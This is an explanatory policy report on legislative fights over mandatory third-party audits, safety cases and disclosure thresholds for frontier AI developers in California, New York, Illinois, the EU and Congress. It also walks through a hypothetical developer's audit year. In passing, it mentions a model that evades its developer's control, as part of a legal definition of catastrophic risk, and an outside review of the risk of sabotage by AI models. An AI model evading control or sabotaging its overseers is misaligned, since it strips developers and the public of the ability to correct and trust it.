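# Developer resistance to mandatory third-party audits and threshold-based safety disclosures for frontier AI

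## What mandatory audits and threshold-based disclosures would require

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2024, US state legislators, and more recently members of Congress, have proposed requiring these companies to undergo third-party audits and disclose their safety evidence once a model or company passes a set threshold. A third-party audit here means an examination by an outside body that ends with a stated conclusion about whether defined criteria are met. Most developers opposed the 2024 and 2025 bills that contained such requirements. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic came to support legal mandates, while trade groups continued to object. That July, Illinois became the first state to enact an audit requirement. It takes effect in January 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway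 and colleagues, 2026).

These laws concern catastrophic risk, which Illinois defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

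Much of an audit would start from the developer's safety framework, its published account of how it measures severe risks and what it will do about them. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025 (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*). Outsiders and many of a company's own employees have little way of knowing whether it follows its framework.

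### Testing a model, auditing a company, judging a risk

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" to cover assessment, evaluation, auditing and verification by outsiders, and legislators use such terms just as loosely. The differences matter because a company can welcome outside testers but resist an auditor, or accept an auditor who checks its paperwork but resist one who questions its judgment.

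Testers measure what a model does by setting it biology problems or hacking exercises, or by trying to get around its safeguards with prompts. Often they compare its scores with those of models they have already evaluated and infer how risky it is, a method that the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls a relative capability assessment. A tester can then report whether the model completed the tasks set, with the prompts and tools used. A success is solid evidence of an ability, but a failure is weaker evidence because a better prompt might have drawn the ability out. The Frontier Model Forum, a body made up of developers, warns in its guidance on third-party assessments that small changes of wording can shift results. It also warns that a test of knowledge about pathogens may measure general microbiology and not the ability to make a weapon. Even a good test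 doesn't show how likely anyone is to come to harm, which depends on who can use the model and what obstacles they face.

A compliance auditor examines the developer's conduct rather than the model, reading records and interviewing staff to check whether the developer did what its safety framework or the law required. Homewood and colleagues distinguish this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough to contain the danger. A developer can pass a compliance audit by following a weak framework exactly, or fail one by missing a step in a demanding framework, even if the lapse endangered nobody.

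An auditor's conclusion is more trustworthy the more the auditor has seen. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor accepts much of the company's information without checking it. Only at the highest level could the auditor rule out significant deception by the company. They judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

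An independent risk assessment is an outsider's judgment of how dangerous a model is, based on testing it and reviewing its safeguards. The clearest legislative version is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced in July. Large developers would undergo a yearly compliance audit. The very largest would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by government, to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The bill defines safeguards as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner op-ed from Fathom, which promotes the IVO model, describes the work as a crash test of the product, "not an audit of whether a lab lived up to its word."

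The crash-test comparison makes audits seem somewhat more clear-cut than they are, because a risk assessor has to weigh many pieces of evidence, most of which come from the company. In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck Shlegeris distinguishes generating facts from analyzing evidence. Specialists who measure dangerous capabilities generate facts, while the evaluation group METR was analyzing evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Shlegeris expects outsiders to produce only a small share of the facts that bear on the overall risk. He finds it odd that papers on auditing, including Brundage and colleagues', treat the two jobs as one, since they require different skills and one organization need not do both. He also notes that when an assessor's conclusion rests on private facts it cannot publish, the public has to take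 the conclusion on trust.

### Thresholds, and what a crossing sets off

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the standard account of the three kinds of threshold in use or under discussion.

- A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP, used to train a model. Regulators can measure it early and easily, but it tracks danger poorly, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter.
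- A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. It tracks danger better, and testers can check it, with the difficulties just described.
- A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. US aviation has one: failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Nobody can yet estimate AI risk with anything like that confidence.

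The laws passed so far combine a compute threshold with a revenue test to determine which companies have the heavier duties. Capability thresholds apply later, within the safety framework, and the developer sets them. A company can therefore cross the legal line with a model that counts as harmless under its own framework. It can also stay below the line with a dangerous model if that model was trained with little compute.

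A developer that crosses a threshold can be required to publish information. In Illinois, a large developer must post a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments before or when it releases a new frontier model. A developer that crosses a threshold can also be required to file confidentially with an agency, which gives officials more detail but gives the public none.

The most demanding disclosure that a threshold can trigger is a safety case, which the developer must present to outsiders before release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The developer makes a claim, such as that the model cannot meaningfully help anyone build a biological weapon, and sets out the tests, assumptions and conditions the claim depends on. Reviewers then look for bad inferences. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a common one is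 treating the absence of evidence as evidence of absence. If the law also makes the developer wait for the reviewers' answer, the disclosure requirement works much like a permit requirement.

### One developer's year

Calder is a hypothetical company with $4 billion in annual revenue and $8 billion in AI spending. In this example, it is subject to a law that matches the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as the state Senate passed it. Other proposals would change several parts of the example.

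In January Calder finishes the main training run of a new model slightly below the legal line of 10²⁶ operations. It then spends two months on reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards. Illinois counts this later training too, so the total passes the line in March. Developers and advocates disagree about whether operations, money or abilities should bring a model under the law, and about who should write the capability thresholds. Under the Illinois text, Calder writes them. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set limits on risk.

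In April the staff carry out a self-assessment, meaning that the developer tests its own model and judges the results. Calder has promised in its framework to add extra safeguards to any model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, and the new model scores high enough to trigger them. Staff add filters that block dangerous requests, pay specialists to attack the filters, and decide that the remaining risk is acceptable.

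The deepest disagreement of the year is probably over whether that verdict should be enough. The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments complement internal work and do not replace it, and describes developers engaging outsiders at the times and depths most likely to be informative. Brundage and colleagues reply that safety staff have a conflict of interest, because they are under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the same dispute in Europe. Industry objects there that the outside evaluation required in the EU's code of practice went beyond the EU's AI Act, while Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insists that companies should not "grade their own homework".

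In May Calder writes a risk report, a periodic account of the dangers its models pose and the risk left after safeguards. The Illinois text requires a narrower document, a summary for the state's emergency management agency, normally every three months, of catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models. *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes that the law require a full public report at least every six months, covering what the models can do, the threats the company is tracking, the safeguards and the remaining risk. Under that proposal, someone who reads only the public version should reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk to someone who has seen everything.

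Calder's lawyers want to redact the section on how the filters work. A detailed description would help an attacker, but an outside biologist can't judge the filters without it. The Illinois text lets Calder make the redactions but requires it to describe and justify them. Under Anthropic's scheme, an independent evaluator would read the full version and state publicly whether the redactions were appropriate.

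In June Calder hires an auditor. Homewood and colleagues list the plausible candidates, from the Big Four accounting firms to specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, and think pairing an accounting firm with a specialist might work. The Illinois text bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and forbids payment that depends on the result. But it lets Calder choose and pay the auditor, which allows evaluator shopping, in which a company picks the evaluator it expects to be most lenient. Anthropic suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best of them to developers at random.

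Access takes up July and August. The auditor may see all reasonably necessary materials, unredacted, though Calder can require the team to read them on its premises without taking notes. The two sides can disagree about what is necessary. Organization charts and policies are easy to show. Staff interviews take more effort, and access to code and monitoring systems exposes information that a rival or a foreign intelligence service would want. Developers worry about leaks and lost staff time, while advocates worry that the auditor will see only policies.

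The auditor then turns the framework into a list of checks. In the framework, Calder promises to run the biology tests on the version of the model it releases. The test logs show that staff used a version three weeks older.

The auditor's September report lists the older test version as a material deviation, gives the staff's explanation that later changes affected only the model's tone, recommends a fix, assesses Calder's internal controls and concludes that the company substantially complied. Within 30 days Calder must post a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Whether the filters would stop a capable attacker is still unknown, because nobody asked the auditor to assess that. Under the House bill, a company of Calder's size would also have an IVO working on that question and reporting at least every six months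 to Calder and a new Under Secretary of Commerce simultaneously. Advocates who want the IVO's answer consider the compliance audit too limited. Opponents object that the science cannot yet support such a verdict.

Calder's chief executive approves the release in November. The Illinois text leaves that decision to her. She could have released the model in May, before the auditor arrived, because the audit is yearly and releases don't have to wait for it. Homewood and colleagues describe stricter arrangements a company could adopt, such as delaying certain actions until it complies with the key parts of its framework.

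A separate dispute is whether anyone outside the company should have the power to block a release. The House bill gives that power to neither the auditor nor the IVO. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend or restrict the model. Anthropic suggests options to legislators ranging from fines to bans on further releases, possibly only with a court's approval. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines an intermediate design, mandatory pre-release testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline, so the strength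 of the check would depend on how many testers CAISI had.

By December, Calder has given the model new tools and adjusted its filters. Brundage and colleagues warn that audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks of such changes. They want a new review after each major change and automated monitoring in between. Calder would need auditors more or less permanently under that approach, whereas under the Illinois text its next audit would be due in a year.

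### The audit clause and the rest of the bill

The bills that required audits also contained other requirements. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and would have placed duties on the operators of large computing clusters and on the auditors themselves. CSIS counts the shutdown provision among the bill's most controversial parts, and none of the later bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York has one.

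A company that opposed SB 1047 may have been objecting to any of this. This report therefore counts a company as resisting audits only if it objected to the audit clause itself. If a company opposed a bill as a whole, its view of the audit clause is unknown unless it addressed the clause in letters or testimony.

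## How audit requirements were dropped or weakened in 2024 and 2025

Four texts from 2024 and 2025 at some stage required developers to use outside auditors or testers: California's SB 1047 and SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Legislators removed the audit requirement from SB 53 six weeks after adding it. The RAISE Act also lost its audit requirement, though published summaries differ on when. SB 1047 still had its audit clause when Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, and the clause was by then stricter in some respects than in the July version. The EU's drafters kept a duty to use outside testers but narrowed it and added exceptions.

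### California's SB 1047

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), written by State Senator Scott Wiener, went through ten rounds of amendment between March and August 2024. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and to heavily retrained versions of those models. Legislative staff estimated in June 2024 that the most advanced existing models had used about a tenth of that computing power, so the bill was aimed at future models.

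In the June 5 version of California's SB 1047, outside auditing was voluntary, and a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have run an optional accreditation scheme for auditors. Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made auditing compulsory. *SB 1047* (2024), the committee's staff analysis for the June 18 hearing, explains that from January 1, 2028, a developer would need a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before it could use a covered model or make it available to anyone else.

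This clause went further than any other in the four texts, because an auditor could have kept a model off the market by withholding the certificate. The same analysis stated that the bill did not create a state-sponsored licensing regime. That is hard to reconcile with making it illegal to release a model without a certificate from a state-accredited auditor.

About two weeks after adding the certificate requirement, the California Legislature replaced it in the July 3 text with a yearly audit, still starting in 2028. The auditor would report on the steps the developer had taken to comply, any failures, and the state of its internal controls, and the lead auditor would sign the report. Developers no longer had to wait for the audit before releasing a model. This was the most important change to the clause in the bill's history, but it is unknown who asked for it because bill prints do not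 record who requests amendments.

The changes that the bill's opponents are better known for came in August. According to Tech Policy Press's legislation tracker, amendments made "after industry engagement" scrapped the Frontier Model Division, replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, limited the attorney general's power to act before any harm occurred, and protected startups that fine-tune existing models. None of these amendments changed the duty to hire an auditor. Under the text that the California Legislature passed at the end of the month, audits would begin on January 1, 2026, two years earlier than in the July version. Developers would have to give the auditor unredacted materials, publish a redacted copy of the report, and show the full report to the attorney general on request. Auditors who knowingly made a material misrepresentation would face civil penalties. The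 Government Operations Agency, an existing state body, would write the rules for audits.

The audit was also broader than the ones legislators proposed later. The auditor had to check compliance with a whole section of the bill, which required developers to follow their own protocols and also to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The section also banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such a harm. An auditor could hardly certify compliance with those duties without forming some view of whether the safeguards were good enough. The clause was therefore nominally a compliance audit but included part of an independent risk assessment, as defined earlier.

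Three trade associations, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. The passages from CalChamber's letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in June concern clauses other than the audit requirement. In them, CalChamber objected to the shutdown requirement and complained that developers had to judge whether a model qualified for an exemption before training it, when they could find out only by training it. The committee addressed both complaints at the same hearing where it made audits mandatory, abolishing the exemption and narrowing the shutdown requirement.

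Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, which ended its proposed audit requirement without replacing it. In the part of his veto message that legislative staff later reproduced, he agreed that California should adopt safety protocols but rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He didn't mention audits in that passage. He appointed a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to recommend what should come next.

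### California's SB 53

The recommendations in the working group's June 2025 report included third-party audits, according to *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* by MultiState, a company that follows state legislation. Wiener's new bill, SB 53, was meant to carry out the report, but the July 8 version contained no audit requirement. It relied instead on developers publishing a safety protocol and, for each new model, a transparency report.

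The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which had made audits compulsory in SB 1047, also added them to SB 53. Committee staff explained the amendment in *SB 53* (2025), written for the July 16 hearing. Starting in 2030, third parties would audit large developers every year for compliance with their own safety protocols. The committee chose that date to give "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. It also exempted smaller companies by adding a revenue test of $100 million to the compute threshold. Wiener later said the committee's changes were jointly agreed.

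This clause was already much weaker than SB 1047's, because it started four years later and measured the developer only against promises it had written itself.

SB 53 lost its third-party audit requirement on August 29, 2025, when California's Assembly Appropriations Committee decided its suspense file, a batch of 261 bills with costs to the state, in a single sitting. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2025), a transcript of the hearing, shows the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, announcing that the bill would pass "as amended to strike the third party audit requirement", with the revenue test raised from $100 million to $500 million. She gave no reason for the decision, and nobody discussed it.

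Wicks described the changes to many other bills as "author's amendments", but not the changes to SB 53, which is a small clue that the committee rather than Wiener was behind the cut. California's budget problems, which she discussed at the start of the hearing, are unlikely to explain much of it, because developers would have paid for the audits and the first was more than four years away.

Wiener amended the bill again on September 5, and it returned to the privacy committee for a second hearing on September 11. In a new analysis for that hearing, also titled Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), staff gave a fuller explanation, writing that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The removal of the audit comes first in a list of thirteen changes. Others cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and ended the attorney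 general's power to adjust which companies the law covered. Staff gave this explanation for the list as a whole and did not attribute any change to a particular opponent.

The published excerpts from the trade groups' letters don't mention audits. CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. In the excerpts printed in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis for the Assembly floor vote, they object to the revenue test, the treatment of companies that modify other companies' models, the risk to trade secrets, the whistleblower rules and the penalties. Audits had been out of the bill for a week or more by then, so the groups had no reason to mention them. The Chamber of Progress letter is better evidence because it includes an objection to a $100 million threshold, so it probably dates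 from before the cuts. In the excerpt printed in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) for the previous version of the bill, the group also objects to the definition of catastrophic risk, the safety protocols and the transparency reports, but not to audits.

The developers were mostly silent in public. Anthropic announced its support in September, after the audit requirement had been removed, and its letter praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. At the September 11 hearing, as recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Assemblymember Diane Dixon asked Wiener why the large platforms weren't taking a position. He said he couldn't speak for them. Both he and Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, described negotiations with the governor's administration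 and other stakeholders, but Billen was referring to the latest amendments, which were made after the audit requirement was removed.

Two disclosure requirements replaced the audit. A large developer must describe in its published framework how it approaches using third parties to assess catastrophic risk. When it releases a model, it must also summarize the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by reporting that.

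These disclosures are less detailed than those in the July bill, which would have required developers to publish the results of any assessment by an outside contractor, how much access the assessor had before release and for how long, whether the assessor was independent, and what limits the developer had placed on what the assessor could tell the public or officials. Legislators removed all of that detail along with the audit. Losing the detail may have mattered more in the short run, since the reporting would have started years before the audits, which were due to begin in 2030.

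The committee passed the bill 12 to 1. It cleared the Assembly 59 to 7 on September 12 and the Senate 29 to 8 a day later, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy, and Newsom signed it at the end of the month. The law has been in force since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53, published in November, describes a system in which companies design their own risk management and government bodies verify their claims. It still deals with early choices about implementation, such as how detailed the frameworks should be, and concludes that California will have to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

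### New York's RAISE Act

As introduced in 2025, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have required large developers to hire third-party auditors to verify their compliance and to submit annual reports to the attorney general, according to MultiState.

Sources conflict on whether the RAISE Act required third-party audits when New York legislators passed it in June 2025. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* lists them among the duties in the bill sent to Governor Kathy Hochul. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York first passed an audit requirement and then dropped it during months of negotiations. The *Guide to the RAISE Act*, which describes the bill as of mid-2025, instead lists a yearly duty for developers to review their own safety and security protocols.

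Legislators probably removed the audit clause before the June vote. MultiState attributes the audit requirement only to the bill as introduced, and notes that an earlier amendment deleted the whistleblower protections. The bill that passed was S 6953-B, and the B marks a second revised print, so legislators had two opportunities to remove the audit too. A short news summary could also easily confuse an annual review with an annual audit. However, the NYU account gives a specific order of events, so some doubt remains.

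New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed on December 19, 2025, no longer includes an audit requirement. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) describes the follow-up bill that Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in January 2026, which confined the heavier duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), published in July by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, compares the finished New York law with those of California and Illinois and states that only Illinois requires independent audits. A bill drafted to amend the New York law is further evidence, because it would add a section requiring each large developer to engage a "third party verifier" every year, which would be unnecessary if the law already required an audit.

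New York's law instead follows California's model closely. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report on new models before deploying them, and notify the state of serious incidents. The maximum fine for repeat violations also fell, from $30 million in the bill as eWeek described it to $3 million. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights attributes the removal of the audit requirement to negotiations "featuring heavy industry influence", but it names no company and quotes no letter. If the clause was removed before June, the lobbying of the governor's office in the following months cannot have caused its removal, though the same companies may well have made the same case to legislators earlier in the year.

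### The EU's Code of Practice

Unlike the American bills, the EU code is voluntary. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a way for developers to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law. Its safety and security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training passes 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them and run adversarial tests, but only the code expressly requires them to bring in outsiders.

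Independent experts wrote the code in successive drafts. The third draft, of March 2025, would have required developers to obtain an independent external assessment of systemic risk, including model evaluations, before putting a model on the market. The final version keeps only the model evaluations, so outsiders test what the model can do and the developer decides whether the resulting risk is acceptable. The code also does not require an outside body to certify that a company has followed its own framework, the only requirement that all the American audit clauses shared.

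Under the final text, a signatory must have adequately qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own testing, unless one of two exceptions applies.

The first exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which has usually been through the code's full process. The developer has to show that the new model creates no materially different way for the harm to occur, that it scores at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and that no known design change would increase the risk. A model that outperforms its predecessors at planning work with pathogens, for instance, could not qualify for the exception for biological weapons risk. The exception is therefore likely to apply more to minor releases than to the frontier models that the dispute is about.

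The second exception, which is looser, applies if the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite having searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. Whether it applies depends largely on how hard the developer looks and how strictly it defines "qualified". A developer that uses this exception must treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. As a partial check, a signatory that uses either exception must justify it in the model report it sends to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

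Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the full code. xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed the safety and security chapter, which includes external evaluation, but declined the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta declined the entire code. Joel Kaplan, its chief of global affairs, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta still has to comply with the Act, but it can do so by other means, which need not include an outside evaluator.

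The Act's obligations for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and under its timetable the Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. At the end of 2026 the enforcement powers were only four months old, and there had been little time to test the second exception in particular.

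### Who objected to the audits themselves

It would be easy to run these histories together into a story in which developers killed the audits. The evidence for that is uneven.

The best-documented objection to outside scrutiny itself comes from Europe, where industry complained that the external evaluation in the code went beyond the Act, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies. For SB 53, committee staff said that legislators dropped the audit, among other things, to meet opposition concerns. The staff were in a position to know, so this is good evidence that some opponent disliked the clause, but they did not say which one.

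More of the evidence concerns opposition to the texts as a whole, including the trade groups' campaigns against SB 1047 and SB 53 and Meta's refusal to sign the code. This opposition counts as resistance to audits only if it includes an objection to the audit clause itself. SB 1047's opponents won several changes to the bill in August, but the audit clause became stricter.

The groups opposing SB 53 plausibly asked in private for the audit requirement to be removed, but this is an inference. CCIA and the Chamber of Progress both opposed the Illinois bill in 2026. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, they and the trade group NetChoice did so expressly because they thought an audit requirement was premature. They may have held the same view a year earlier, but their position in 2026 is weak evidence that they made such a request in 2025, and even weaker evidence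 of what any individual developer wanted.

| Text | Original duty | Final duty | Known objectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Optional at first; then, from 2028, an accredited auditor's certificate before use or release | Yearly audit from 2026, with a redacted report published; vetoed, so never law | CalChamber, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, to the bill; their objection to the audit is not documented |
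| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Yearly audit of compliance with the developer's own protocol, from 2030 | No audit; developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators | Unnamed opponents, to a package of provisions including the audit; CalChamber, TechNet, CCIA, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, to the bill |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Yearly reports based on third-party audits of compliance | No audit; published framework, model reports and incident reports, from 2027 | Industry in general, according to NYU Stern; no company named |
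| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter (2025) | External assessment of systemic risk, including model evaluations, before release | External model evaluations, with two exceptions; binding only on signatories | Industry, to the external evaluation; Meta, to the whole code |

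## The case against mandatory audits

Committee staff did not name the opponents whose concerns led legislators to narrow SB 53, but two trade groups opposed its audit clause in letters from August 2025. On August 12, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2025) told Governor Newsom that the audits would be unworkable and would drive innovation out of California. On August 21, the Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2025), whose members then included Microsoft and OpenAI, wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, and devoted a section of its letter to arguing that the audits were premature. Wicks's committee removed the clause eight days later, though the timing doesn't prove that BSA caused the cut.

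Two months after legislators passed the New York bill, CTA also described it as requiring audits. That makes it a little less likely that legislators removed the audit clause before the vote.

### What the opponents of SB 1047 wrote

Most opponents of SB 1047 were worried about things other than its audit requirement. In August 2024, when the audit clause was already in the bill, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) criticized developers' liability for what others do with their models, the shutdown requirement, and the requirement that data centers check their customers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the bill premature and said it would duplicate federal work. NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups argued in a joint letter that the harms in question were "entirely theoretical". None of them mentioned audits, and neither did Anthropic (2024) when it asked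 for a long list of amendments in July.

Senator Wiener singled out OpenAI's letter. According to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, he said that the company had not criticized "a single provision of the bill". This was a slight overstatement, because OpenAI (2024) did criticize who would run the system. It named three parts of the bill: the safety and security protocols, enforcement by the state attorney general, and a Board of Frontier Models within a state agency. It argued that federal agencies should handle such risks because they have more expertise in national security, and that states would compete with them for scarce specialists. But OpenAI did not object to what the protocols would have to contain, and it did not mention auditors.

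Google, Meta and Microsoft also wrote long letters to lawmakers but said little in them about the bill's whistleblower protections, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). This matters to the argument over audits because employees are the other main source outsiders have for learning that a company has broken a safety promise.

Two critics did address the audit clause: the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) and Anthropic (2024). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom on August 21 that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but he listed the audits among his remaining concerns.

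### Auditing without an agreed standard

Trade groups most often object that auditors would have no standards to audit against. Meta made an early version of this objection, about testing, in June 2024. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta vice president Rob Sherman wrote that SB 1047 would create "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", because there were no benchmarks for the safety tests the bill called for. Andreessen Horowitz extended the objection to audits in August, arguing that without standard measures of AI safety, both auditors and the companies they examined would struggle.

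BSA made the most careful version of this argument a year later. It argued that AI auditors need professional standards, like those accountants follow when they audit companies, before a law relies on them. It said that developers had few ways to identify a reputable auditor, and that auditors would have no uniform standards to apply. BSA also doubted that anyone could measure whether a model would "materially contribute" to a catastrophe, as SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk required. In May 2026, NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) objected more strongly, arguing that companies would face penalties of up to $3 million under a law with key phrases, such as "meaningful human oversight", that neither they nor their auditors could interpret.

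The best short reply comes from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose committee added the audit to SB 53. She says in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) that developers would define their own safety protocols, publish them, and then have to follow them. The auditor would therefore hold a company to its own promises. Calder's auditor could establish that staff had tested the wrong version of the model without having any view on how to measure biological risk.

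The reply works for promises as concrete as Calder's. It works less well when a framework commits the company only to "appropriate" safeguards, because the auditor must then either accept the company's interpretation of the word or supply a different one.

The objection is much stronger against audits that assess whether safeguards are good enough, as SB 1047's partly did and the House bill's IVOs would. Supporters of SB 1047 argued in *Setting the Record Straight*, a response to House Democrats who opposed the bill, that many leading developers had already promised the White House they would do what the bill required. They added that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published guidance in July 2024, which the bill did not make compulsory. Although the promises are good evidence that developers thought they could test their models and reduce the risks, they do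 little to show that two outsiders would reach the same verdict from the same results.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, defends the House bill because it leaves detailed technical standards out of the statute and instead licenses verifiers to judge each framework, so the system can change as best practices change. That is a sound reason for drafting the law this way, but the verifiers would still need a method that works.

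It is also unclear when opponents would consider the field ready. SB 53's audits would have started in 2030, and BSA doubted that even this left enough time. In August 2026, BSA (2026) opposed California's SB 813, which would have the state register IVOs. Amendments a day earlier had made clear that no company would have to hire one, yet BSA still called the scheme premature. It wants legislators to decide first which uses of AI need outside verification, and standards to come from international bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, where one committee has already published more than 20 AI standards.

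That order is sensible in principle, but BSA gives no date and no test of readiness, and auditors have little reason to train for work that nobody is buying. Miller (2025), in *California AI bill could jumpstart audit industry, but big tech isn't happy*, described this problem in the auditing of automated-decision tools. Only a handful of companies did independent audits, and a legal requirement could have gotten the industry started.

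BSA's criticism of the auditors' credentials is more useful to legislators because they could address it by adding requirements to a bill. SB 813 would not require an IVO to have experience with comparable work, hold a recognized accreditation, or show independent validation of its methods.

### State rules and the federal draft

Developers and trade groups have also argued that states should not write these rules. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) warned Newsom of a "patchwork" emerging from some 1,000 bills in state legislatures. It proposed that California treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI or had signed the EU's code of practice.

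SB 53 still contained its audit clause that month, so under the proposal an agreement with CAISI could have taken the audit's place. OpenAI's summary of its letter does not discuss this. CAISI's work with OpenAI concerned what the company's models could do in areas that affect national security, while the auditor would have checked whether the company kept its own promises.

Andreessen Horowitz also objected to SB 1047 on constitutional grounds, claiming that the bill burdened interstate commerce far more than it benefited California and that it covered developers with no connection to the state. A federal law would avoid both problems.

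When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it accepted that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state laws, but argued that AI would advance before Washington agreed on them. By then the bill had no audit clause, so Anthropic was responding to objections to state regulation in general.

A better test of the patchwork argument came in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. They presented it in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* as the answer to risks that "don't stop at state lines". CAISI's director would license and oversee the IVOs under the draft, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that large developers would undergo an audit every six months. For three years, states would lose the power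 to regulate the development of AI models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

The draft offered industry the single national rulebook it had asked for, with audits included. NetChoice praised the federal standard and called the draft a great start, but it wanted changes to what it called an "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing rules that could expose trade secrets. NetChoice, at least, still objected to audits under a single set of rules. OpenAI, however, moved toward a legal mandate in 2026, which suggests that its complaint about state rules was sincere.

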